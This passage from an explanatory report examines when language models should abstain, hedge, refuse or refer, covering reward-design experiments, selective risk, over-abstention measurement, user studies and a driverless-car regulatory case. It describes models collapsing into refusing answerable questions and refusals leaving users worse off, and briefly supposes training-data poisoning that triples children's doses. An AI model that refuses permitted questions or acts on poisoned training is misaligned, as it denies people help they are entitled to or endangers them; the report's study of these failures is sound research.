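A model that solves half the answerable questions should abstain only when *u* is above 83% if its explanations are always wrong, but above 60% if they are always right. The rewards therefore encourage abstaining at a lower *u* when the model can correctly explain the problem.

Abstain-R1's rewards also encourage guessing when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because a wrong answer isn't penalized but "I don't know" loses a point. They are designed for cases like the illegible pill bottle and would be a bad way to stop a model from inventing Kalai's birthday. Liang and colleagues report that the trained model abstained and explained itself much better than the original model, and that it was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger system, on unanswerable questions.

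### Why answer rates collapse

A penalty for errors can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering on a set of 500 other easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it still got 94% to 97% right.

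The cause is in how reinforcement learning makes its adjustments. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers, and *v* the internal score that determines *a*. Training changes *v* in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\,\bigr],$$

where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and λ is the penalty for a wrong one. The term with β is an anchor that developers commonly add to hold a model near its original behaviour, here the original score *v*<sub>0</sub>.

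The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies everything else. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The hard questions lower *v*, and because part of the adjustment is the same for all questions, *v* falls for the easy ones too. Once the model hardly ever answers, the factor is so small that neither the reward for answering easy questions nor the anchor can bring the answers back. When Che and colleagues tested this by removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

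A developer could easily miss the collapse. Abstaining always scores zero, so the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress. Recovery is possible but slow. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model also stopped answering within ten steps, and most answers came back only after more than 6,000 steps.

Raising the penalty may not make the model more careful in the right way either. Methods such as TruthRL's divide each attempt's lead over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that only one of *G* attempts is an answer and that it earns *r*, while the others abstain and earn 0. The average is *r*/*G*, the standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*, and the answer's adjusted score is

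$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\pm\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The size of *r* cancels out, leaving only its sign. For a model that rarely answers, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%.

These experiments used short factual questions, one family of models and training mixtures designed to meet the conditions for collapse. TruthRL's models still answered some questions, although most would have lost points by answering every question. Less artificial training usually seems to produce a fairly cautious model whose answer rate is hard to change.

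In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to control TruthRL's coverage, the share of questions it answers, by changing the reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of *r*, answering should have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of a correct answer is above (1 + *r*)/2. That threshold is 0% at a reward of −1, 5% at −0.9, 25% at −0.5 and 50% at 0, so coverage should fall gradually as the reward rises. In the experiments, it dropped sharply between −1 and −0.9 and then changed little.

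Across three models and three sets of questions, changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% when it should have fallen. Wei and colleagues had more success with the same three rewards on CRAG, where abstentions rose from 15.4% to 33.7%, so the reward can sometimes work. But each new setting requires another round of training, while an operator can change a confidence threshold in a moment.

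Che and colleagues suggest training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then having it abstain in deployment when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the model reports confidence *c*, its reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² when the answer is right and 1 − *c*² when it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when *c* equals the probability *p* that the answer is right, and that maximum is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*).

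This reward can favor a less accurate model. A model that is right 40% of the time earns 0.76, but one that is always wrong and assigns its answers zero confidence earns 1. Che and colleagues fix this by adding a large enough bonus for right answers. With a bonus of 2, the first model earns 1.56 and the second still earns 1. In their tests, this training improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method would work for confidence that the model states in words.

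### Learned abstention compared with a threshold

Zhang and colleagues' main question, in October 2026, was whether abstention training teaches a model anything that a threshold couldn't provide. A trained model may make fewer errors because it is better at choosing what to decline, or simply because it has become better at answering. To separate these effects, they set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, and split selective risk as follows:

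$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{e}{c}-g-\frac{1-c}{c}\,d.$$

Here *e* is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is coverage. The gain in answering, *g*, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. The rejection precision, *d*, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

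Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300 of them, including 252 it would have got wrong. Its rejection precision is 84%, and 148 of its 700 remaining answers are wrong, a selective risk of 21.1%. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, 113 errors remain and the selective risk falls to 16.1%.

TruthRL's rejection precision averaged 84.29%. A threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 84.64% without training the model. A threshold on the probability of the answer's words averaged 59.47%, hardly better than declining at random. Random declining would have scored about 55%, because the original models got about that share of the questions wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average gain of 5.07 points from better answers.

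If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train for those and leave abstention to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select. Reinforcement learning first rewards only right answers. Afterwards, a probe of the model's internal activity scores each answer, and the system withholds those below the threshold. The table compares average selective risk at the coverage of each trained model. (UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining as training proceeds.)

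| Abstention training | Trained model | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with a threshold, so these two forms of abstention training were counterproductive in these tests. The two-step method had a selective risk 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Compared with TruthRL, its selective risk was 1.5 points lower on average across three abstention rewards, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

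The two-step method's small lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. The method was 5.05 points better on that model but 0.30 points worse on the other two. Combining the approaches may help. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL, the combination sometimes beat the two-step method at low coverage, though a probe can't recover answers to questions on which the trained model has already abstained.

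The tests covered three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions from memory, so it is unclear from them whether the result holds for larger models, long medical conversations or agents. The researchers also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, which is the most favourable setting for a threshold. Accuracy training can also damage the model's confidence signals, so they had to fit a new probe afterwards. Still, a developer who wants to train a model to abstain should first check that this works better than the simpler combination of accuracy training and a probe with a threshold.

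### Measuring over-abstention

A benchmark of only unanswerable questions would give a perfect score to a model that declined everything. Precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, guards against this, but it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. With 500 of each, 400 of its 450 abstentions are appropriate, a precision of 89%. With 50 unanswerable questions and 950 answerable ones, 40 of its 135 abstentions are appropriate, a precision of 30%. If most real questions have an answer, a model with high precision on a benchmark can still decline many answerable questions in ordinary use.

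Liang and colleagues use the false-unknown rate, the share of answerable questions to which the model replies "I don't know". This rate doesn't depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, but it counts every abstention on an answerable question as a fault, even if the model would have answered wrongly. Strictly speaking, a model over-abstains only when it would have answered correctly, so measuring over-abstention requires finding out what the model would have said.

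To find out whether a model could have answered the questions it declined, Che and colleagues forced it to answer, and Zhang and colleagues checked the original model's answers. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 answerable questions and would have got 6 of those 30 right. The false-unknown rate is 30%, but over-abstention is only 6%. On multiple-choice questions, even the 6% can overstate the problem, because some of the six may be lucky guesses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined.

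Agents need a different test, because abstaining may be right for one version of a task and wrong for another. AgentAbstain pairs flawed tasks with sound versions, so it catches both failures to abstain and needless abstentions. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 79.0% of the flawed tasks and 76.5% of the sound ones correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 65.4% and 90.5%. Their overall scores are nearly identical, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing an agent to make bank transfers.

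### New subjects and later training

The best evidence that trained abstention carries over to new questions comes from TruthRL. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG alone and tested on three other sets of factual questions. With retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on one set, from 49.0% to 14.9% on another and from 73.0% to 15.9% on the hardest, while its share of right answers rose on all three. On the school mathematics problems on which R-Tuning had failed, the model trained with TruthRL declined to answer only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model.

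Those results are encouraging, but all the questions have short answers that are easy to mark, so the results don't show how the model would respond to a patient who describes a headache but doesn't mention their stiff neck. Abstention also doesn't seem to be a single skill. Kirichenko and colleagues followed a series of models through post-training and found that supervised training improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when essential context was missing.

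Later training can change when a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four small open models, choosing those they estimated had the most influence on abstention. Replacing the responses in those examples with abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers made the models decline fewer. Changing randomly chosen examples had less effect. The paper also cites earlier research in which abstention learned from example replies transferred poorly between subjects, and fine-tuning sometimes eroded it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should therefore retest abstention afterwards, even if the developer tested it thoroughly before release.

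## Refusing, hedging or referring: what to do at the limit of competence

Thresholds and training determine whether a model answers, but not what the user gets when it doesn't. "I don't know" is only one possibility. Suppose someone develops a rash after starting a new antibiotic and asks whether to keep taking it. A model that isn't reliable enough on rashes to give a plain answer could respond in at least five other ways.

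| Response | Example | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't tell what this rash is." | Wrong answers | Every right answer the model would have given |
| Hedge | "It's probably a mild reaction, but I'm not certain." | Too much trust in the answer | Some trust in right answers too |
| Ask for missing facts | "Is your face swollen, or are you short of breath?" | Errors caused by what the user left out | Time, and it's no use if the model wouldn't know what to do with the reply |
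| Give general information | What drug rashes usually look like, and which signs mean an emergency | Errors about this particular person | The user has to apply it to their own case |
| Refer | "Ring your pharmacist today." | The model having the last word | Nothing is gained unless someone better is available |

If someone taking medication asks an AI model about a rash, a refusal can't contain a false statement about the rash, but it can still do harm. The next tablet is due at six o'clock, and the person has to decide whether to take it.

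The Model Spec's rule on regulated advice favours general information, which is often a sensible compromise. But the user still has to apply that information to their own case. The reply that seems to have led a man to season his food with sodium bromide was probably general information, a true statement about what can replace chloride.

Most of these responses are easy to combine. A competent pharmacist asked about a rash would check for swelling, say what the rash probably is, list the danger signs and name a doctor to call, all in under a minute.

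### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Unnecessary hedging therefore makes a right answer rank lower. For example, if a model gives the correct, widely published hash of "hello" but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI marks the reply as having minor issues.

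The ranking isn't enough to choose a response, because the model has to choose before it is clear whether its answer is right. A hedged answer is better than no answer only if it is right. Choosing between them requires the probability that the answer is right and some idea of how far apart the outcomes are in value. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10 points, a hedged right answer 8 and no answer 0, and the model is 80% likely to be right. The table below varies only the penalty for being wrong.

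| Question | Confident wrong | Hedged wrong | Average if confident | Average if hedged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | −8 | −5 | **6.4** | 5.4 | 0 |
| A household repair | −40 | −10 | 0 | **4.4** | 0 |
| A child's dose | −200 | −50 | −32 | −3.6 | **0** |

Every row obeys OpenAI's ranking, and each has a different winner.

OpenAI supplies some of what is missing in a rule of thumb: the model should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the worse the consequences of an error, the more explicit the doubt should be. This is a good rule. It explains why nobody needs a warning about the year a film came out, and why someone about to swallow a tablet does. (Both the rule and the ranking are guidelines, which a developer or user can override.)

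"No answer" also covers replies of very different quality. In OpenAI's example of a hard competition math problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" counts as a violation, while describing two failed attempts and offering to try more has only minor issues. A flawed solution that flags its doubtful assumption gets the same grade as the failed attempts, although the ranking would put a hedged wrong answer below no answer.

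OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, such as the saver's belief that the ISA allowance was £25,000, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The October 2026 version keeps the underlying principle, since its value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports this and the removal of most of the detailed style guidance, but doesn't mention the ranking. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking is best treated as OpenAI's position in 2025.

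### Two users with the same rash

OpenAI's ranking gives "no answer" a fixed place, but the value of not answering in practice depends on what the user does next, which varies from user to user.

Suppose two users ask a model whether to stop taking an antibiotic, and the model is 80% likely to be right. One user can see a doctor today, who would be right 95% of the time. The other lives two days' travel from the nearest clinic and has nobody to call. Either user would be right half the time by guessing, or 65% of the time after reading some general information. Asking one good question about the symptoms would raise the model's accuracy to 88%.

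The model's response also affects whether users go to the doctor. Suppose that among users with a doctor nearby, none go after a confident answer, 50% go after a hedge, 60% after a refusal or general information, and 90% after a clear referral. Those who don't go follow the model's answer if it gave one and otherwise guess. All these figures are invented, but not outlandish. Here is how many users out of 1,000 end up doing the right thing.

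| Response | Doctor nearby | No doctor within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 800 | 800 |
| Refuse | 770 | 500 |
| Hedge | 875 | 800 |
| Ask, then answer | 880 | **880** |
| General information | 830 | 650 |
| Refer | **905** | 500 |

Referral is the best single response for people who can see a doctor, but it ties for the worst for people who can't. The model's confidence is 80% for both groups, so a confidence threshold couldn't be used to distinguish them.

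In symbols, let *q<sub>r</sub>*(*a*) be the probability that the user takes action *a* after response *r*, and let *V*(*a*) be how well that action turns out on average. Then

$$\text{value of response } r=\sum_a q_r(a)\,V(a).$$

A confidence score estimates only the value of following the model's answer. It doesn't estimate the value of seeing a doctor or guessing instead, or which of these the user will choose.

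The bare refusal does worse than a confident answer even for people with a doctor nearby, because 400 of them stay at home and guess. If *q* is the share who go to the doctor, refusing beats answering only when 0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.8, so more than two thirds must go. A referral does better than a refusal here because it gets more people to go.

A developer who can't tell which users have a doctor within reach has to choose one policy for everyone. With these numbers, referring everyone to a doctor is better than confidently answering everyone only if fewer than about 26% of users lack access to one. A hospital's own app might meet that condition, but a free chatbot with users all over the world might well not.

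There is a cheaper way out, which is to ask, "Can you see a doctor today?" The answer may be worth more than another detail about the rash. The model could also ask about the symptoms, give its view and refer the user in the same conversation. If 90% of those with a doctor nearby still went, 943 of them would do the right thing, and the others would lose nothing. The danger is that the answer reassures people into staying at home. If fewer than about 36% still went, a referral with no answer would be better for that group. Warren Tierney, whose chatbot called cancer "highly unlikely", may have been a case of this. (The table also counts every wrong decision alike. If one of them could be fatal, sending people to the doctor becomes more important than these totals suggest.)

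### How people respond to doubt

The example assumed that half the users with a doctor nearby would heed a hedge. Experiments show that people respond to expressed doubt, though rather crudely.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
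| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Chance could easily account for the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

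The wrong hedge can lead people to ignore a good answer. If the model is 80% likely to be right but opens with "I'm not sure, maybe", almost everyone will ignore what it says. "Fairly sure" doesn't work very well either, even though the share of people who follow an answer worded that way, 68%, is close to 80%. People who need a probability of 70% before acting should always follow the answer, and those who need 90% never should, but "fairly sure" persuades about two thirds of each group.

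This is an argument for giving a number, which models should avoid under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec unless someone asks for one. That default is easier to defend in casual conversation than in medicine. But a percentage is only as reliable as the model's calibration, and a precise-looking 95% from an overconfident model could do more harm than "I think". Readers may also not know how to interpret the number. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with medical questions, several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its uncertainty values, which made the values hard to use.

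Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its replies included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that a hedge can prevent errors, though it is slightly uncomfortable that the more effective wording makes a program sound more like a person.

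Hedging is most useful when it marks the answers that are uncertain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

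Steyvers and colleagues also showed people explanations worded with different degrees of certainty, then picked out the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though still less well calibrated than the model's. The result comes from selecting among responses after the experiment, so it doesn't show how people would adapt to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. They might learn to read the wording more accurately or stop noticing it.

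General warnings look less useful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested 400 people in the United States on either reasoning questions from the law school admission test or estimates of quantities. Participants answered alone, saw a model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, some saw the advice with uncertain passages highlighted, and some saw advice that left the final answer implicit. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice but generally no better at deciding when to follow advice, presumably because they also distrusted some of the good advice. Each person answered only two questions, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

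People who already distrust chatbots may not need a warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, many participants checked the answers even when the system showed no uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. The experiment's prominent links and search tool made checking unusually easy, which the researchers suspect encouraged it. Other participants didn't check and said they had trusted the AI. They are the people who most need a hedge, but it isn't clear that they would heed one.

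### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Chatbots include medical disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They searched the replies for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model cannot replace a doctor. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

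Even in 2022, about three quarters of the answers to written questions carried no disclaimer. The study also looked for stock warnings. A stock warning such as "I am not a doctor" is true whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas a hedge such as "I can't tell this mole from a melanoma" is about one particular answer. A model could drop stock warnings and still hedge. The five chatbots that Tiller and colleagues audited rarely gave either.

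Users' tastes probably explain part of the decline. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing, and said the changes reflected user feedback. It also said the update made answers more accurate, and a more accurate model needs fewer caveats. But users complain about the caveats that annoy them, which aren't always the unnecessary ones. Someone who has decided that a sore throat is nothing may find "see a doctor" annoying even when they need to see one.

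### The case against hedging

If a model hedges every answer, readers reasonably learn to ignore the hedges, because they don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. If it attaches a warning to all 1,000 answers, a reader who sees the warning faces a 20% chance of error, the same as a reader who knows only the model's average. If it instead hedges only 250 answers, and 125 of those are wrong, the other 750 contain 75 errors. The reader then faces a 50% chance of error on a hedged answer and a 10% chance on any other.

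The remedy is therefore to hedge selectively, but a model that can't tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones will hedge more or less at random. Selective hedging also doesn't help when an answer is wrong but confident, such as advice to walk to the car wash to get a car washed. A standing disclaimer would cover that case. This is the best argument for keeping disclaimers, but it isn't a strong one if people have stopped reading them.

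A company could also use hedging to improve its figures too easily, since adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer would reduce its model's confident errors to zero. OpenAI's ranking discourages this by placing a hedged right answer below a confident right one. A test would also have to discourage it, by recording how often the model hedges when it is right.

Some hedges also leave the user with nothing to do. In the British trial, GPT-4o told a volunteer acting out a brain haemorrhage to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted. "If your neck is stiff, go to hospital now" would have expressed just as much doubt about the diagnosis, and a real patient could have acted on it that night.

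### The case against refusing

Refusals cause harm that developers don't see, because it happens after the conversation ends. There are few good measurements of what people do after a refusal. Nahar and colleagues showed that people strongly dislike bare refusals, but people can be dissatisfied without being worse off.

Refusing or referring probably does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask. Someone with a family doctor loses a few minutes, but someone who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer may lose the only advice they were going to get, even if it was mediocre. Poor people deserve better than an unreliable chatbot, but withholding its answer doesn't provide them with a doctor. A developer can justify withholding it on those grounds only where the answer is worse than what people would do unaided.

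In the British trial, the control group, who mostly used search engines, did at least as well as the people with chatbots. This suggests that a refusal in 2024 would have done the average participant little harm, although critics of refusals often say that people will turn to worse sources. The result may not hold for newer models, which score much better on medical conversations, or for people who are less able to judge search results. Some information is also too important to withhold. For example, a model that can't identify a rash can still list the signs of a dangerous allergic reaction. OpenAI lists easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information among its highest-level commitments for ChatGPT.

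The remaining objection is that refusing is paternalistic. In its October 2026 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism when it substitutes its own judgment for the user's. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the user.

Refusing for lack of competence is not in itself paternalistic. A doctor who says "I don't know what this is" makes no judgment about what the patient can handle. The charge of paternalism is fairer when a model has an answer that is 80% likely to be right but withholds it in case the user relies on it too heavily. The model could instead hedge, giving the user both the answer and the reason to doubt it.

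Whether hedging is enough depends on how people respond to it. Kim and colleagues found that expressed doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers without eliminating it, so some people will follow a bad answer however clearly the model qualifies it. Users can decide for themselves whether to risk ruining a cake. But if a parent is measuring a dose for a child, the child bears the risk without having read the warning, so the case for withholding the number and sending the parent to a pharmacist is much stronger.

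## Whether competence gaps count as a safety risk

People who agree on the facts about confident errors can still disagree about whether such errors are a safety problem or an ordinary fault in a product. The label affects who inside a company works on the problem, and what the company may claim when its figures improve. The argument for calling competence gaps a safety risk goes like this:

1. Confident errors sometimes cause serious harm.
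2. Developers can foresee that harm.
3. Developers can reduce it by changing how the model behaves.
4. If a product can cause serious harm that its developer can foresee and reduce, that is a safety risk, whatever anyone intended.
5. So competence gaps that lead to such errors are a safety risk.

Only some competence gaps count as a safety risk. Getting a computer scientist's birthday wrong, for example, seldom hurts anybody. A gap also doesn't count if the model's output reliably warns the user about it.

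### Harm, foresight and control

The medical and legal evidence is enough to support the premise that serious harm sometimes happens. It doesn't show that chatbots do more harm than good, but the argument doesn't depend on their doing so. In the British trial, people with chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as people without them. A drug that damages the livers of a few patients has a safety problem even if it cures thousands.

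*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a better reason for doubt. It suggests that systems that only make recommendations typically have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control something directly, such as an industrial process. That is true when the person who gets the recommendation can recognise a bad one. Someone who asks about a dose usually doesn't know enough to do that. And the agents that cancelled a flight before noticing a contradiction in their instructions acted directly rather than recommending something.

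Developers can foresee kinds of harm much more easily than particular cases. Anyone could predict that some people would act on wrong or incomplete health answers, but nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that a man would season his food with sodium bromide. Gaps that nobody has found yet are harder cases, because a developer knows that its model will invent some facts but not which ones. Similarly, a town council can't say where the next pothole will open, but it knows there will be one, so it inspects the roads and gives people a number to ring.

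Reducing a model's errors doesn't always reduce harm. A stricter threshold for answering can increase harm if the people who get no answer guess badly. The premise about reducing harm therefore requires that a developer can reduce the harm itself, which seems possible for some uses and doubtful for others.

The danger remains even if no change to the model would help. The developer can still keep the model out of that use, and Shah and colleagues include avoiding deployment in extreme-stakes settings among their remedies for mistakes. The premise about control is therefore more about who is responsible for acting than about whether a risk exists.

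### One wrong dose, three causes

Much of the disagreement is about the words "whatever anyone intended". Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid medicine to give a small child. The right dose is 5 millilitres, but the chatbot says 15, with no warning. This could happen in at least three ways.

- Sabotage: someone with access to the training data planted examples that triple children's doses.
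- A slip: the model normally gets this dose right, but this time it miscopied a figure at the end of a calculation.
- An unflagged guess: the model had almost no information about this medicine in children and produced a plausible number.

In all three cases, the parent reads the same sentence and the child swallows the same overdose. If the sabotaged answer is a safety failure, it is hard to see why the other two would not be, though the three causes differ in other ways.

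| | Sabotage | Slip | Unflagged guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame? | The saboteur, and the developer if its security was poor | Perhaps nobody, if slips are rare and the developer tested for them | Whoever trained the model to answer regardless, or knowingly released it in that state |
| What would have prevented it? | Control over who can change the training data | Working out the dose again | Abstaining, or sending the parent to a pharmacist |
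| What if someone asks 1,000 times? | 15 ml every time, or only when a hidden trigger appears | 5 ml nearly every time | Many different doses, or the same wrong one repeatedly |

Blame depends on more than malice. A nurse who doesn't know a child's dose and makes up a number has done something much worse than a nurse who misreads the label, which anyone might do, although neither wanted to hurt the child. We can't sensibly blame a model this way, but we can blame people who rewarded it for guessing and then offered it to parents.

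The methods of prevention overlap more than the table suggests. A separate program that checks every dose against a pharmacist's dosing guide would stop all three errors, provided the guide lists the medicine. It would be weakest against sabotage, since a saboteur can look for medicines the guide leaves out. A model that guesses doesn't seek out those medicines, but it may still get their doses wrong, because medicines too obscure for the guide are probably rare in the training text too.

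The evidence may not show which cause was responsible. An investigator who asks the model 1,000 times and gets 15 millilitres every time can't distinguish sabotage from a misprint the model learned from a website, at least not without searching the training data. A company that reserved the word "safety" for deliberate harm wouldn't know whether it had had a safety incident until the investigation was over, and other parents would be asking the model the same question in the meantime.

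### Safety and reliability in engineering

Engineers distinguish safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm. A lift that locks its brakes at the slightest fault may strand people every week without ever dropping anyone, so it is unreliable but fairly safe.

A less reliable language model can be safer than a more reliable one. Suppose model A answers 990 of 1,000 questions about drug doses correctly and gives the other ten wrong answers without warning. Model B gets only 900 right, but it flags 98 of its 100 errors. If people heed the flags, B is safer because it makes only two unflagged errors, compared with A's ten. Whether a reliability failure is also a safety failure depends on its consequences. For example, a dead battery is much more dangerous in a pacemaker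 than in a camera.

The car industry has separate standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function as designed isn't good enough for the situation. For example, low sun might dazzle a camera that is working as designed.

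ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. When a danger is known, the developer improves the function or restricts where people may use it. The developer looks for unknown dangers by testing widely and monitoring the car after release. A language model's competence gap is very similar to what the standard calls a functional insufficiency, and the unknown dangers correspond to the kinds of question that nobody thought to test.

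The comparison is weak in one respect, because a carmaker says what each function is for. A lane-keeping system is for marked roads, and anyone can check how well it works there. A general-purpose chatbot is for more or less anything people type into it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes some of the risk from such products to misunderstandings about what they can do and poor guidance on using them safely. It also warns that some faults may appear only in real use, so even a good test can't settle whether a product works. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that the usual methods of software safety assume people explicitly programmed how the system makes its decisions, which isn't true of a trained model.

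### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A regulator recently treated a limit of competence as a danger in itself. On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, which operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo taxi tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

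Waymo said there was no collision or injury on Route 101. It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Neither point persuaded the DMV to leave the freeways open. Even if Waymo's average is accurate, it doesn't show how the cars behave around road works, just as a good average across health questions can hide a high error rate on children's doses.

The danger was also foreseeable by then. Earlier in the year, Waymo had suspended freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, where cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective measures.

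The case meets every condition in the argument except one, because no confident error had yet caused serious harm. A regulator that responds to a hazard acts before anyone is injured, which seems right when the hazard is a car driving towards road workers.

California's ban covers all freeways, although most stretches have no road works. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get its freeway permission back, it has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Banning all freeways makes sense because a rule against entering closed roads wouldn't help if the trouble is that the car doesn't recognise them, but the car can recognise a freeway. Similarly, if a language model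 can't tell which of the doses it gives are guesses, a rule for it would have to use something it can detect, such as that the question is about a child.

(Cars and chatbots differ in who takes the risk. Road workers never agreed to share the road with Waymo's software, while most people who consult a chatbot chose to. That makes the case for a ban stronger with cars, but it's no comfort to the child in the dose example, who didn't choose anything.)

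### How lists of AI risks classify competence gaps

Lists of AI risks nearly always include confident errors, under various names. Amodei and colleagues called them accidents, meaning cases where designers had a certain task in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by cause: the designer chose the wrong objective, had no practical way to check the objective often enough, or chose a good objective but the system made bad decisions because of poor training data or a weak model. Competence gaps mostly belong in the last group, where a system with perfect beliefs would have done the right thing.

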